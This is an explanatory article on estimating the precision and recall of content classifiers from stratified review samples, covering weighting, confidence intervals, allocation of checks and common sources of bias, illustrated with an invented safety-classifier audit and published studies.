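The redrawing has to follow the original design. Each simulated audit should contain 200 conversations from each flagged category and 2,000 unflagged ones, with each group drawn separately. Redrawing from all 2,600 at once would let the number from each stratum vary, although the real audit fixed those numbers.

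For the invented audit, the middle 95% of the bootstrap recall estimates would run from about 66% to 94%. The Taylor standard error gives a similar range, 64% to 96%. Neither range is very reliable with so few misses. Each additional miss in a simulated audit lowers recall by several points, so the estimates cluster around separate values instead of forming a smooth curve. About 2% of the simulated audits would contain no misses and give a recall of 100%. If the real audit had found no misses, every simulated audit would also contain none, and both the bootstrap and the Taylor formula would give zero uncertainty about the misses.

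The bootstrap works well when the sample contains more misses. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, tested it in simulations where samples contained about 10 or more misses on average. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true recall 93% to 96% of the time. They point out that the bootstrap is easy to use, but that a formula is needed to work out in advance how to divide a sample between flagged and unflagged items. The bootstrap is also convenient for measures whose variance is hard to derive, such as an average of recall over several categories.

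Some audits also report an effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same sampling error as the weighted sample. A common formula is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The invented audit has an effective sample size of about 2,040 out of 2,600, but this figure doesn't reflect that the recall estimate depends on four misses. Pinterest's dashboards show the number of violations found alongside the effective sample size for a similar reason. In the simulation with worsening risk scores, the effective sample size hardly changed, but the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%.

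### Which figures need weights

Some measures can be read directly from the counts of checked items. Which ones depends on how the company chose the items:

| How items are chosen | Direct from the counts | Needs weights or other data |
|---|---|---|
| At random from everything | All measures | None |
| Separately from flagged and unflagged items | Precision, share of unflagged items that are harmful | Recall, specificity, prevalence |
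| Separately from each flagged category and from unflagged items | Precision in each category, share of unflagged items that are harmful | Overall precision, recall, specificity, prevalence |
| Separately from known harmful and known harmless items | Recall, specificity | Precision |

The invented audit belongs in the third row. Reviewers found 80 harmful conversations among 200 weapons flags, so the estimated precision for weapons is 40%, regardless of the weight. In medical terms, sampling by test result gives the predictive values directly. Calculating recall and specificity requires the weights because both combine items from the flagged and unflagged groups. The last row describes a typical benchmark, which measures recall directly but not precision in real use.

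A simple random sample needs no weights, but it measures precision inefficiently when flags are rare. If the company drew 2,600 conversations at random from the whole million, only about 26 would be flagged, and the standard error of precision would be about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the stratified sample. The standard error of recall would be about 8 points with either design, because a random sample would contain about five misses and the stratified one contains four.

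Shang and colleagues faced this problem at Yahoo Mail, where they wanted to measure the precision and recall of email classifiers to within 5 points. In their illustrative random sample of 5,000 emails, the classifier had flagged only 160, and the margins of error were 5.3 points for precision and 6.2 for recall. They recommended checking more of the flagged emails and correcting recall afterwards:

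recall = 1 / (1 + (1/k) × (share of unflagged items that are harmful / precision))

Here k is the number of flagged items divided by the number of unflagged ones. At the invented company, k is 10,000 / 990,000, or about 0.0101. Precision is 79% and 0.2% of unflagged items are harmful, so recall again comes to 80%. The formula is useful when someone has the two rates and the relative sizes of the groups but not the individual verdicts. But it needs the overall precision, so a company that samples by category has to weight the categories first to calculate it.

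### Recall by category

A company may want to know which kinds of harm its classifier misses. To find out, reviewers have to assign a category to each miss as well as a verdict. Suppose that of the four misses, one was about self-harm, one was about weapons and two were about fraud. Each represents 495 conversations. Assuming that every correct flag is also in the right category, the estimates are:

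| Category | Correct flags | Misses in sample | Estimated misses | Recall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5,400 | 1 | 495 | 92% | 8 points |
| Weapons | 400 | 1 | 495 | 45% | 25 points |
| Fraud | 2,100 | 2 | 990 | 68% | 15 points |

The classifier appears to catch most conversations about self-harm and fewer than half of those about weapons, but each figure depends on one or two conversations. If reviewers had found no missed weapons conversations, estimated recall for weapons would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 29%. Even if the classifier had missed 495 weapons conversations, an audit of this size would find none of them about 37% of the time.

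A second miss would change the self-harm figure less, lowering recall from 92% to 85%, because that category has many more correct flags. Recall is therefore especially hard to measure in a category with few correct flags, and checking more of the flags hardly helps. Even if the company read every weapons flag, the standard error for weapons recall would still be about 25 points.

Precision by category is much more reliable. Each estimate is based on 200 checked flags and has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points.

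The same method works for any group the company has recorded, such as users in one country or conversations in one language, by adding up the weights of the checked conversations in that group. Dobi and colleagues designed Pinterest's system to do this, so one daily sample provides estimates by country, by the age of the content and by where on the site people saw it. When Pinterest knows the total number of views in a group from its logs, it can use that total as the denominator instead of estimating it from the sample. The invented company could do the same for precision by language, because it can count the flags in each language, but not for recall, because it doesn't know how many harmful conversations there were in any language.

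### Averages over categories and overall figures

The simple average of the three recall figures, called the macro-average, is 68% and gives every category equal weight. The overall recall, called the micro-average, is 80%. It counts every harmful conversation equally, so it mainly reflects self-harm, which accounts for about 60% of the estimated harmful conversations.

Precision has a similar gap. The simple average of 90%, 40% and 70% is 67%, while overall precision is 79%. The simple average equals the pooled, unweighted figure because the company checked the same number of flags in each category.

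Overall recall is the probability that the classifier catches a harmful conversation picked at random. The macro-average shows failures in small categories more clearly. If the classifier caught half as many weapons conversations as before, and the number of harmful conversations stayed the same, recall for weapons would fall from 45% to 22%. Overall recall would fall by only 2 points, to 78%, but the macro-average would fall by more than 7 points, to 61%.

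The macro-average is also less certain than overall recall, with a standard error of about 10 points compared with 8 in the invented audit, because the poorly measured weapons figure gets a third of the weight. It also depends on how the company draws its categories. Splitting fraud into phishing and investment scams would give fraud half the weight instead of a third and change the average, even if the classifier's verdicts stayed the same. If the company considers a missed weapons conversation worse than a missed fraud conversation, it could weight each category by the severity of its harm, but it would need to publish those weights for anyone else to interpret the result.

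## How can stratification by category bias the result?

When stratifying by category leads to biased figures, the bias comes from mistakes in drawing the sample, analyzing it, or deciding what its results apply to. The choice of strata does not cause it, since the weighted estimates in the invented audit would be right on average whatever strata the company used.

### Badly chosen strata

Suppose the invented company had ignored its categories and divided the 10,000 flags at random into strata of 6,000, 1,000 and 3,000. About 79% of the flags in each stratum would be correct. If reviewers checked 200 flags from each and the company weighted the results as before, estimated precision would still average 79% over many audits, but its standard error would rise from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points because the strata would no longer separate reliable flags from unreliable ones.

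In Pinterest's simulation, worse risk scores also widened the confidence interval but caused almost no bias. Dobi and colleagues found that good scores narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with sampling by views alone. But relying on the scores too heavily, by raising them to the fourth power, made the interval nearly three times as wide as using them unchanged.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes another simulation, in which checkers tested a language model that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes on its conversations with firms. They drew 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the model's score distribution. After weighting, estimated recall averaged 95.1% (the true value was 95.0%) and estimated precision averaged 90.9% (the true value was 90.8%). Simple random samples were also right on average, but their recall estimates varied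 more than twice as much.

These results hold only if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection, which *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) also assumes for audits with unequal sampling. The results are also not guaranteed if the analysis doesn't account for those chances.

### Pooling equal samples

In the invented audit, pooling equal samples without weights gave an estimated precision of 67% instead of 79%. If weapons had been the most reliable category rather than the least, the estimate would have been too high.

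Pooling can distort recall much more, because a low error rate in a very large group can add up to a lot of misses. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied how people review pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) written by AI agents. A rule-based classifier sorted people's comments into instructions to an AI agent, commands to automated tools, and human review, which covered everything else. The researchers then checked 800 comments. They drew equal numbers from each class the classifier had assigned, and human review got a double share because they had merged two earlier classes:

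| Researchers' verdict | Labelled agent instruction | Labelled tool command | Labelled human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instruction | 189 | 0 | 10 |
| Tool command | 0 | 200 | 7 |
| Human review | 11 | 0 | 383 |
| Checked | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The paper reports a recall of 95.0% for agent instructions because the classifier correctly labelled 189 of the 199 in the sample. It labelled the other ten as human review, and they made up 2.5% of the checked comments with that label. Their effect on recall depends on how many comments were labelled human review overall, including those that weren't checked. If there were 1,000 of these for every 100 comments labelled agent instructions, about 94.5 of the 100 would be real agent instructions, and about 25 more would be among the 1,000. Recall would then be 94.5 / 119.5, or 79%.

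The paper also gives the real counts, so it is possible to calculate a weighted recall for each kind of pull request:

| Comments | Labelled agent instruction | Labelled human review | Recall for agent instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the checked sample | 200 | 400 | 95% |
| On AI-written pull requests | 3,154 | 7,175 | 94% |
| On human-written pull requests | 72 | 4,128 | 40% |

On AI-written pull requests, the ratio between the two labels happened to be close to the sample's two to one, so pooling caused little bias. On human-written ones, people rarely address an AI agent, and the classifier probably missed more instructions (about 103) than it found (about 68). Recall for tool commands also falls, from the reported 96.6% to about 86% on AI-written pull requests and 75% on human-written ones.

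These weighted figures are rough. Duma and colleagues published one table for both kinds of pull request, so the figures assume that the classifier makes the same errors on both. The 40% also depends on only ten misclassified comments. The paper's main comparison still holds after the correction. Within the same repositories, the classifier labelled 26% of people's comments on AI-written pull requests as agent instructions, and 1.6% of their comments on human-written ones. Correcting for the classifier's errors raises the 1.6% to about 4% and barely changes the 26%.

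Equal samples can also make recall look too low. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) tested a rule for deciding which research papers belonged in a literature review. The rule included 1,870 papers and excluded 840, and a separate rater judged 120 from each group. In the sample, the rule had a recall of 87.2% and a specificity of 70.8%. Weighting the results by group size raised recall to 93.8% and lowered specificity to 52.1%, because each checked paper represented about 16 papers in the included group but only 7 in the excluded group. Safety classifiers usually leave far more items unflagged than they flag, so equal samples will nearly always overstate their recall instead.

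Deliberately choosing difficult cases causes a similar problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined an automatic scorer that looks for unsupported claims in chatbots' answers to questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The scorer's precision was 68% in an audit of 550 answers that included many difficult ones, and 87% in a more representative audit of 288 answers. Another language model supplied the reference labels in both audits.

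Difficult cases help show how a classifier fails. But weighting them requires knowing how much more likely each one was to be selected, and someone who searches for hard examples may not have recorded that.

### Categories nobody checks

Suppose the invented company's reviewers had skipped the 3,000 fraud flags. The audit would have estimated about 5,800 correct flags in the other two categories. Overall precision could then be anywhere from 58%, if every fraud flag was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. The company could report 83%, the precision of the 7,000 flags it did sample from, but that would assume fraud flags are as reliable as the rest, when they are less reliable.

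*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* has a gap like this. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a ranking of the main security risks in applications that use language models. The study compared an expert vote on 20 candidate risks with 6,639 reports of real incidents. Of these, 6,297 were security reports from software vulnerability databases. The other 342 came from a database of AI harms and controversies, on subjects such as deepfakes and discriminatory algorithms.

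Three language models assigned each report to one of the 20 categories or marked it as out of scope. The researchers then checked some of the labels by hand and used the measured precision and recall to correct each category's incident count. Precision was highest (93%) for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, and lowest (13%) for weaknesses in the databases that some AI systems use to look up relevant text. The classifier tended to confuse these weaknesses with attacks that corrupt a model's data.

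All 323 precision checks were on security reports. For the 342 harm reports, the study used a flat prior, which means it assumed, before seeing any data, that every precision from 0% to 100% was equally likely. The prior's average of 50% comes from that assumption, not from checking any harm reports.

An estimate based on a flat prior can reveal little when there is almost no data. For example, only one label was checked in the category for attacks that use fine-tuning (further training) to undermine a model's alignment. The category's estimated precision is 33%, with a 90% interval from 3% to 78%. A flat prior has the same effect as adding one correct label and one incorrect label to those actually checked. The one real check evidently found an error, so the estimate is one correct label out of three. If the checked label had been correct, the estimate would have been 67%.

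The harm reports are only 5% of the total, but misinformation's high rank in the incident data rests largely on them, and nobody measured the precision of their labels. Misinformation ranked 2nd in the incident data, while the experts ranked it 13th, the largest gap for any category.

Recall was also unmeasured among the harm reports for 16 of the 20 categories. For those categories, the study assumed a recall of about 1%, so each correctly labelled report counted as roughly 100 incidents. With a correction that large, assumptions about a small group can outweigh measurements from a much bigger one. The study warns against treating the disagreement as a measure of how much experts underrate misinformation.

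Applying the precision measured on security reports to the harm reports would have produced narrower intervals, but it would have been hard to justify. Security reports read like engineering notes and harm reports read like journalism, so the classifier may well make different mistakes on them. The flat prior gives wider intervals, which reflect the lack of evidence about the classifier's precision on harm reports.

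*proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking estimates that rely on substitute measurements, flags a validation as unreliable when the checked sample differs too much from the full population for weighting to correct. It recommends collecting more labels, narrowing the claim to the part of the population that people checked, or testing how the result changes under different assumptions. By checking just 50 fraud flags, the invented company could replace the 30-point range with an estimate whose standard error is about 2.3 points.

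### Flags in the wrong category

So far, any flag on a harmful conversation has counted as correct. Suppose reviewers also recorded the type of harm and found that 20 of the 80 harmful conversations in the weapons sample were about fraud, such as scams offering guns the seller never meant to deliver. Each sampled conversation represents 5 flagged ones, so the weapons flags would include about 100 fraud conversations.

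Overall precision would stay at 79%, because the classifier correctly flagged these conversations as harmful. But precision for weapons would fall from 40% to 30%, and recall from 45% to 38%, because the classifier would have caught 300 weapons conversations rather than 400.

Recall for fraud would now have two reasonable values. The classifier flagged 2,200 of an estimated 3,190 fraud conversations under at least one category, which gives a recall of 69%. It flagged 2,100 of the 3,190 as fraud, which gives 66%.

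Which value matters depends on what the company does with its flags. If every flag blocks the chatbot's reply, a scam filed under weapons still gets blocked. But if self-harm flags bring up a helpline number and fraud flags suspend the account, the category matters a lot, because a suicidal user whose conversation the classifier filed under fraud would lose the account and never see the helpline number.

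The bias arises when reviewers answer only one of the two questions. If their instructions ask whether each weapons flag is about weapons, the 20 scams count as errors, and the company would calculate overall precision as 78% instead of the true 79%. The difference is small because weapons is a small category. If, in addition, a quarter of the harmful conversations flagged as self-harm belonged in another category instead, overall precision would appear to be about 65%, although the true figure would still be 79%. Reviewers therefore need to record both whether a conversation is harmful and what kind of harm it involves.

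Estimating fraud recall also requires checking every stratum for fraud. A fraud conversation found in the self-harm sample counts as 30 fraud conversations, and one found in the weapons sample counts as 5. An audit limited to fraud flags and unflagged conversations would miss these.

Misfiling can have a much larger effect in practice. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to sort passages from the terms and conditions of 31 large online services into the categories of harm that platforms use when reporting moderation decisions to the EU. One author checked 75 passages. In deciding whether a passage belonged in any category, the classifier had a precision of 62% and a recall of 100%. When the category also had to match, precision fell to 30% and recall to 43%. Whenever the classifier missed a category, it had given the passage some other label.

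A classifier sometimes puts an item in the wrong category because it reacts to a word rather than its meaning. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that reads child welfare reports and identifies the kinds of drugs they mention. The model labelled one report as involving inhalants, such as glue or aerosols, because the report mentioned tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs". The drugs were cocaine and heroin, so the right labels were stimulant and opioid. A reviewer checking inhalant labels would mark this one wrong, even though the report did involve drug use.

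The reviewer checked about 100 positive labels in each of seven categories. Precision was at least 92% in five of them, but only 56% for hallucinogens and 35% for inhalants. Perron and colleagues suggest that this is partly because words like "gas", "spray" and "acid" often have nothing to do with drug use, and partly because both kinds of drug are rare in the reports, so even a modest number of mistakes makes up a large share of the labels.

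Some items fit more than one category. The OWASP study gives the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation, which fits three of its categories: misinformation, weaponized use of AI, and attacks that work through images, video or audio. A classifier that must choose one will inflate the count for that category and lower the counts for the other two.

Allowing several labels per item avoids that choice but complicates the sampling. In the child welfare study, the model classified about 7,700 reports as involving drugs or alcohol in both of its two runs. Four of the seven categories alone accounted for about 9,600 consistent labels on those reports, so some reports had more than one label. A report with two labels can enter the audit through either category, so it has a higher chance of selection, and adding up the category totals would count it twice.

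Suppose the invented company allowed two labels per conversation, and flagged one conversation as both self-harm and weapons. If the company sampled each category separately at the original rates, the conversation's chance of selection would be 1 − (29/30 × 4/5), or about 23%. Its weight would be 4.4, rather than 30 for self-harm alone or 5 for weapons alone. The company could also avoid the problem by making each combination of labels its own stratum.

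### Filtering before sampling

Because misses are rare among the unflagged items, reviewers may want to search those items for suspicious words first. The researchers in the child welfare study did something similar. To look for misses, they took 100 reports that the model had classified as free of drug problems and ran a keyword search for drug names, street terms and related behaviors before the human review.

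A keyword search like this can help a reviewer who then reads every report with equal care. But if the reviewer uses it to choose which reports to read closely, the check can find only misses that contain a keyword. Reports with a keyword may also be the easiest for the classifier to catch. Both the classifier and the search could miss a report that says a father "wasn't himself again".

The invented company would face the same risk. Suppose its reviewers searched the 2,000 sampled unflagged conversations for keywords and read only the matches. Estimated recall would be 84% if the keywords matched three of the four misses, and 89% if they matched two. True recall would still be 80%, and the company could not detect the error from its own data.

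Rafe and Das (2026) faced this problem on a much larger scale in *Counting the Uncounted* and found a way to correct most of the resulting error. They wanted to count Texas police crash reports that mentioned a pregnant person being involved. A keyword filter reduced 5,018,079 reports to 6,840. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, accepted 5,333 of these. Many of the rejected reports had matched the filter because of ordinary phrases, such as a driver "expecting" traffic to stop.

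To test the model, people read a sample of the 6,840 reports. They deliberately included many that the model was unsure about and weighted the results to correct for this. The model's recall was 99.9%, but only among reports that had passed the keyword filter. A report that described a pregnancy without using any of the keywords could not enter the sample.

Rafe and Das therefore also ran the model on 499,306 random reports from the 5 million that the filter had rejected. It accepted 45 of them. People reached a verdict on 42 of those and confirmed 14. Scaling this up to the whole state suggests that the filter missed about 148 relevant reports and had a recall of 97.3%. Since the model missed almost none of the relevant reports that passed the filter, recall for the two steps together was also about 97%.

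This repair relies on the same model to find what the filter missed, so it can't find a pregnancy that both missed. To check for such cases, people read 1,446 rejected reports, including all 546 that were closest to being accepted by the model, and found no pregnancies. From this, the researchers calculated that the model could have missed at most about 133 more cases statewide among the reports it rejected with less than complete certainty. If it had missed that many, overall recall would be about 95%.

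The remaining reports were those the model had rejected with its lowest possible score. The researchers searched these for 27 more terms, such as "prenatal" and "midwife", and found two matches, neither of which was a pregnancy. This result is reassuring, but it comes from another keyword search, so it doesn't measure how many pregnancies remain.

Rafe and Das used their filter to define strata and sampled from the items it rejected. Using a filter this way does not bias the result, and it can save a lot of work. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes the simplest version, for algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers check every patient the algorithm flagged and a random sample of the rest.

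The same issue affects companies that chain classifiers, because the second stage's recall doesn't count harmful items that the first stage missed. If OpenAI's recall figures for the two stages of ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards (96.0% and 83.8%) applied to the same traffic, the stages together would catch about 80% of harmful items. The figures came from different tests, so this is an illustration of the arithmetic, not an estimate of the system's recall. A company can measure the recall of the whole system by sampling from everything the system didn't block, including conversations that never reached the second stage.

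### When the mix changes

An audit can be free of all these errors and still give the wrong answer a month later. Suppose that a war starts and the invented company's users begin asking about missiles and drones. The classifier again flags 10,000 conversations, but half of them are now about weapons:

| Category | Precision in the audit | Flags in the audited month | Flags in the next month | Estimated correct flags in the next month |
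|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 90% | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Weapons | 40% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraud | 70% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,100 |

If precision in each category stayed the same, overall precision would fall from 79% to 61%. A company that kept quoting the old figure would overstate precision by 18 points. Stratification helps here because the company can combine the old category precisions with the new flag counts, without checking any more output.

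But this correction assumes that weapons flags are as likely to be correct as before, and the event that changed the mix may also have changed their precision. Most of the new questions probably come from people following the news. If only 10% of the 4,000 extra weapons flags were correct, precision for weapons would drop to 16% and overall precision to 49%. Reviewers couldn't detect such a drop from the flag counts alone, so they would have to check some of the new flags.

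A classifier's accuracy can also vary with how prompts are worded. Crayton's scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 in the representative audit, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt wordings, even though the chatbots and the imaginary subjects stayed the same. The samples were small and the differences weren't statistically significant, but it would still be risky to assume that precision measured on one mix of prompts holds for another.

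Pinterest's daily samples pick up changes in the mix as they happen. According to Dobi and colleagues, day-to-day movements in many of its policy areas come less from sampling error than from labelling quality and changes in what people post. Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, and people check a random part of it, drawn by the same method as the rest. When the company updates its risk scores, it compares estimates based on the old and new scores. A large gap would suggest a problem with the sampling, since changing the scores should mainly affect the width of the confidence interval.

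A classifier's overall precision can depend heavily on the mix of categories it labels. In the study of platform terms, precision was 75% for rules about civic discourse and elections, 67% for unsafe products, and only 12% for a catch-all category covering other violations of a platform's terms. The catch-all category accounted for 21% of all labels. Overall precision would probably be lower for a service that attracted many of these catch-all labels than for one that attracted few.

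Because matches were rare, Ranucci and colleagues chose to check 60 passages to which the classifier had given at least one category and only 15 to which it had given none. They did not weight the results. They also had just one annotator, who had no formal legal training and knew what the study was about. They therefore presented the figures as a description of only these 75 passages and used the classifier only for exploratory work.

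Their caution is more necessary for recall than for precision. If they picked the 60 labelled passages at random and the annotator's judgments were sound, the precision of 62% is a reasonable estimate for all labelled passages, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Recall also depends on how many relevant rules the classifier missed in the unlabelled passages. The annotator checked 15 of these passages and found no relevant rules, but even if one in ten unlabelled passages contained one, a sample of 15 would include none of those passages about a fifth of the time.

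## How many items must be checked, and which ones?

Fifteen unlabelled passages are too few to measure recall. The number needed depends mainly on how rare misses are, and for a safety classifier it can reach tens of thousands. A company can reduce that number by choosing carefully which unflagged items to check, but a miss where nobody expected one can still change the estimate a lot.

### Why recall costs more than precision

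Suppose the invented company wants to know its precision to within 3 percentage points. By convention, this means that the estimate should land within 3 points of the truth in 95% of audits, so the margin has to equal 1.96 standard errors. For a share p estimated from n random checks, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p) / n. Setting 1.96 times that equal to the margin e and solving for n gives:

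n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

With a precision of 79%, the company needs to check about 710 random flags, which takes about 6 hours at 30 seconds each.

A margin of 3 points would be useless for the miss rate. The true rate is 0.2%, and anything up to 3.2% would count as close enough, which would allow for more than 31,000 misses. The margin has to be relative to the rate itself. Wei and colleagues aim to get within 20% of the true rate with 95% probability. If r is the relative margin, e becomes r × p, and the formula becomes:

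n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

If the miss rate p is 0.2% and r is 20%, the company needs about 48,000 checks, which take about 400 hours of reading. Because p is now in the denominator, halving it doubles the number of checks.

Multiplying both sides by p gives the number of misses that reviewers should expect to find, which is about (1.96 / r)² and hardly depends on how rare misses are. To estimate p to within 20%, a company has to find about 96 misses. If one unflagged conversation in 500 is a miss, it has to read about 48,000 conversations to find that many. Getting within 10% would take about 384 misses and 192,000 checks.

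An error of up to 20% in either direction puts the estimated number of misses between 1,584 and 2,376, and recall between 77% and 83%. The 48,000 checks therefore estimate recall to within about 3 points, the same margin that 710 checks gave for precision.

Recall changes less than the miss count does. A small relative error r in the miss count shifts recall by about R(1 − R) × r, where R is recall. A company that would accept a margin of 5 points on a recall of 80% can therefore tolerate a 31% error in the miss count, and needs about 20,000 checks.

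Drawing the sample from all items, flagged and unflagged together, has the same problem. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random checks needed to estimate recall, R, is proportional to R(1 − R) divided by the prevalence of harm. At the invented company, a 5-point margin of error would take about 25,000 checks. If harm were as rare as suicidal messages on ChatGPT, which OpenAI estimated at 0.05% of traffic, it would take nearly half a million. The number of checks needed to estimate accuracy doesn't grow this way as harm becomes rarer, so accuracy takes few checks to estimate even when it is uninformative.

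### What four misses can establish

The invented audit found 4 misses, not 96. The Taylor standard error gave a range of 64% to 96% for recall, but that range assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and four misses are too few to justify that assumption.

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is 0.51%, the miss rate at which a sample of 2,000 would contain four or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is 0.055%, the rate at which the sample would contain four or more only 2.5% of the time. In 990,000 conversations, these rates would give between about 540 and 5,060 misses. If the company treats its 7,900 correct flags as known, the interval for recall is 61% to 94%. Allowing for uncertainty in the correct flags would widen it by at most about one percentage point.

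If reviewers had found no misses in 2,000 checks, the company could have said with 95% confidence only that recall was at least about 84%, not that it was 100%. At a miss rate of p, the chance of finding no misses in n checks is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. With 2,000 checks, the miss rate could be as high as 0.15%, which would mean about 1,480 misses in total. The 84% limit would be too high here, because true recall is 80%. An audit of this size would find no misses about 2% of the time, and a 95% limit can be wrong up to 5% of the time.

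If reviewers checked 200 items and found no misses, recall could still be 35%. The company would need about 7,100 checks without a miss to show that recall was at least 95%, and about 37,000 to show that it was at least 99%. A statement that reviewers found no misses therefore means very little unless it includes the number of items they checked.

For small counts, Shang and colleagues mention a simpler fix than the exact interval, which is to add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the sample before using the ordinary formula. Webber compared several methods for document searches and found that the ordinary formula understates the uncertainty about unretrieved documents. Adjustments like adding imaginary results only partly fixed this, and they worked poorly with stratified samples. The most accurate method treated the rate in each stratum as a probability distribution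 based on a prior and the observed counts, drew many values from these distributions and calculated recall for each draw. For the invented audit, this method with a common prior (the Jeffreys prior) gives a range of about 63% to 92%, fairly close to the exact interval.

### Corrected estimates with few misses

The Begg–Greenes correction is just as fragile. Cronin and Vickers illustrate this with an invented cancer scan given to 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The corrected sensitivity is 57%. It depends heavily on those 5 people:

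| Cancers found among 40 people with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One patient's biopsy can move the result by 10 points or more in a study of 500.

Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random sick person than to a random healthy one. The true AUC was 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 10% of people got the definitive test, mostly those with high scores, the corrected estimates averaged 0.758 over 2,000 simulated studies. This is close to the true value, but the middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. A study that gave everyone the definitive test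 would have needed only about 100 people to be equally precise.

Another version of the simulation suggests that the intervals did poorly because the study was likely to find too few misses, rather than because doctors verified too small a share of people. When doctors still verified only 10% of people, but spread them almost evenly over all scores, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. When doctors verified 60%, nearly all with high scores, this fell to 67%.

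The same pattern appears in published medical studies. One study of 435 women tested self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. It had found no misses, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single miss would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%. A study of heart scans in 14,273 patients found 32 misses and reported a sensitivity of 65%. Finding 25 misses would have raised the sensitivity to only 68%, and finding 40 would have lowered it to 62%.

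### Searching where misses are likely

A company can find more misses with the same number of checks if it has some idea where they are. It could score every unflagged conversation with a second model, or use the first classifier's scores, and then sample high-scoring and low-scoring conversations as separate strata. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which uses a language model as a judge to help evaluate another model's answers, forms its strata from the judge's confidence scores.

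Suppose the second model gives high scores to 40,000 of the invented company's unflagged conversations, and these 40,000 contain 1,500 of the 1,980 misses. The other 950,000 contain the remaining 480. The miss rate is 3.75% in the first group and 0.05% in the second. The company still has 2,000 checks and has to decide how to divide them between the two groups.

If stratum h has N_h items and gets n_h checks, the variance of the estimated number of misses is approximately:

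sum over strata of N_h² × S_h² / n_h, where S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h))

Here p_h is the miss rate in stratum h, and S_h is the standard deviation of the verdicts in that stratum, with a miss counted as 1 and anything else as 0. The formula leaves out the correction for sampling from a finite population, which hardly matters at these rates.

One more check in stratum h lowers the variance by about N_h² × S_h² / n_h². If that reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the company could gain by moving a check from the second to the first. At the best allocation the reductions must therefore be equal, so N_h × S_h / n_h must be the same in every stratum. This gives the rule that statisticians call Neyman allocation:

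n_h = n × (N_h × S_h) / (sum of N × S over all strata)

For the high-scoring conversations, N × S is 40,000 × 0.190, or about 7,600. For the low-scoring ones, it is 950,000 × 0.0225, or about 21,350. The high-scoring group therefore gets 26% of the checks, although it is only 4% of the pile:

| Division of the 2,000 checks | High-scoring | Low-scoring | Standard error of the miss count |
|---|---|---|---|
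| Random, ignoring scores | about 81 | about 1,919 | 989 |
| In proportion to size | 81 | 1,919 | 976 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 717 |
| Neyman | 525 | 1,475 | 647 |

Dividing the checks in proportion to size barely helps, because reviewers still mostly read conversations that are almost certainly harmless. Neyman allocation lowers the standard error of recall from 8.0 points to 5.2. The company would need about 4,700 random checks to do as well.

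For rare harms, S is close to the square root of the miss rate. Misses are about 74 times as common in the high-scoring group as in the low-scoring group, so reviewers check its conversations at only about 8 times the rate. Three quarters of the checks still go to the low-scoring group because it is so large that even a tiny miss rate adds up to many misses.

The remaining uncertainty also comes from the low-scoring group. Each checked conversation there represents 644 others, compared with 76 in the high-scoring group. On average, reviewers would find about 20 misses among the high-scoring conversations and fewer than one among the low-scoring ones. Each low-scoring miss they find adds 644 to the estimated total. If the high-scoring estimate is exactly right, estimated recall would be 84% with no low-scoring miss, 79% with one and 74% with two.

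Nearly half of such audits would find no low-scoring misses. In those audits, by the rule of three, there could still be about 1,930 low-scoring misses, and recall could be as low as 70%. The standard error would not reflect this uncertainty, because a stratum with no misses in its sample adds nothing to the standard error.

### A stratum with 13 checks

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of security software, shows how much can depend on such a stratum. Security teams use detection rules to search computer logs for signs of an attack, and they often add exceptions to rules that raise too many false alarms. The researchers wrote a program to find edits that narrow a rule in this way, and it flagged 1,642 of 8,234 edits. One researcher judged 120 edits by hand and found 27 too unclear to decide. From the rest, they estimated a precision of 82.8%, or about 1,359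 correct flags, and a recall of 91.1%.

The unflagged edits fell into four strata:

| Type of unflagged edit | Edits | Judged | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to exceptions | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite with no net change | 354 | 9 | 3 | 118 |
| Exceptions removed | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
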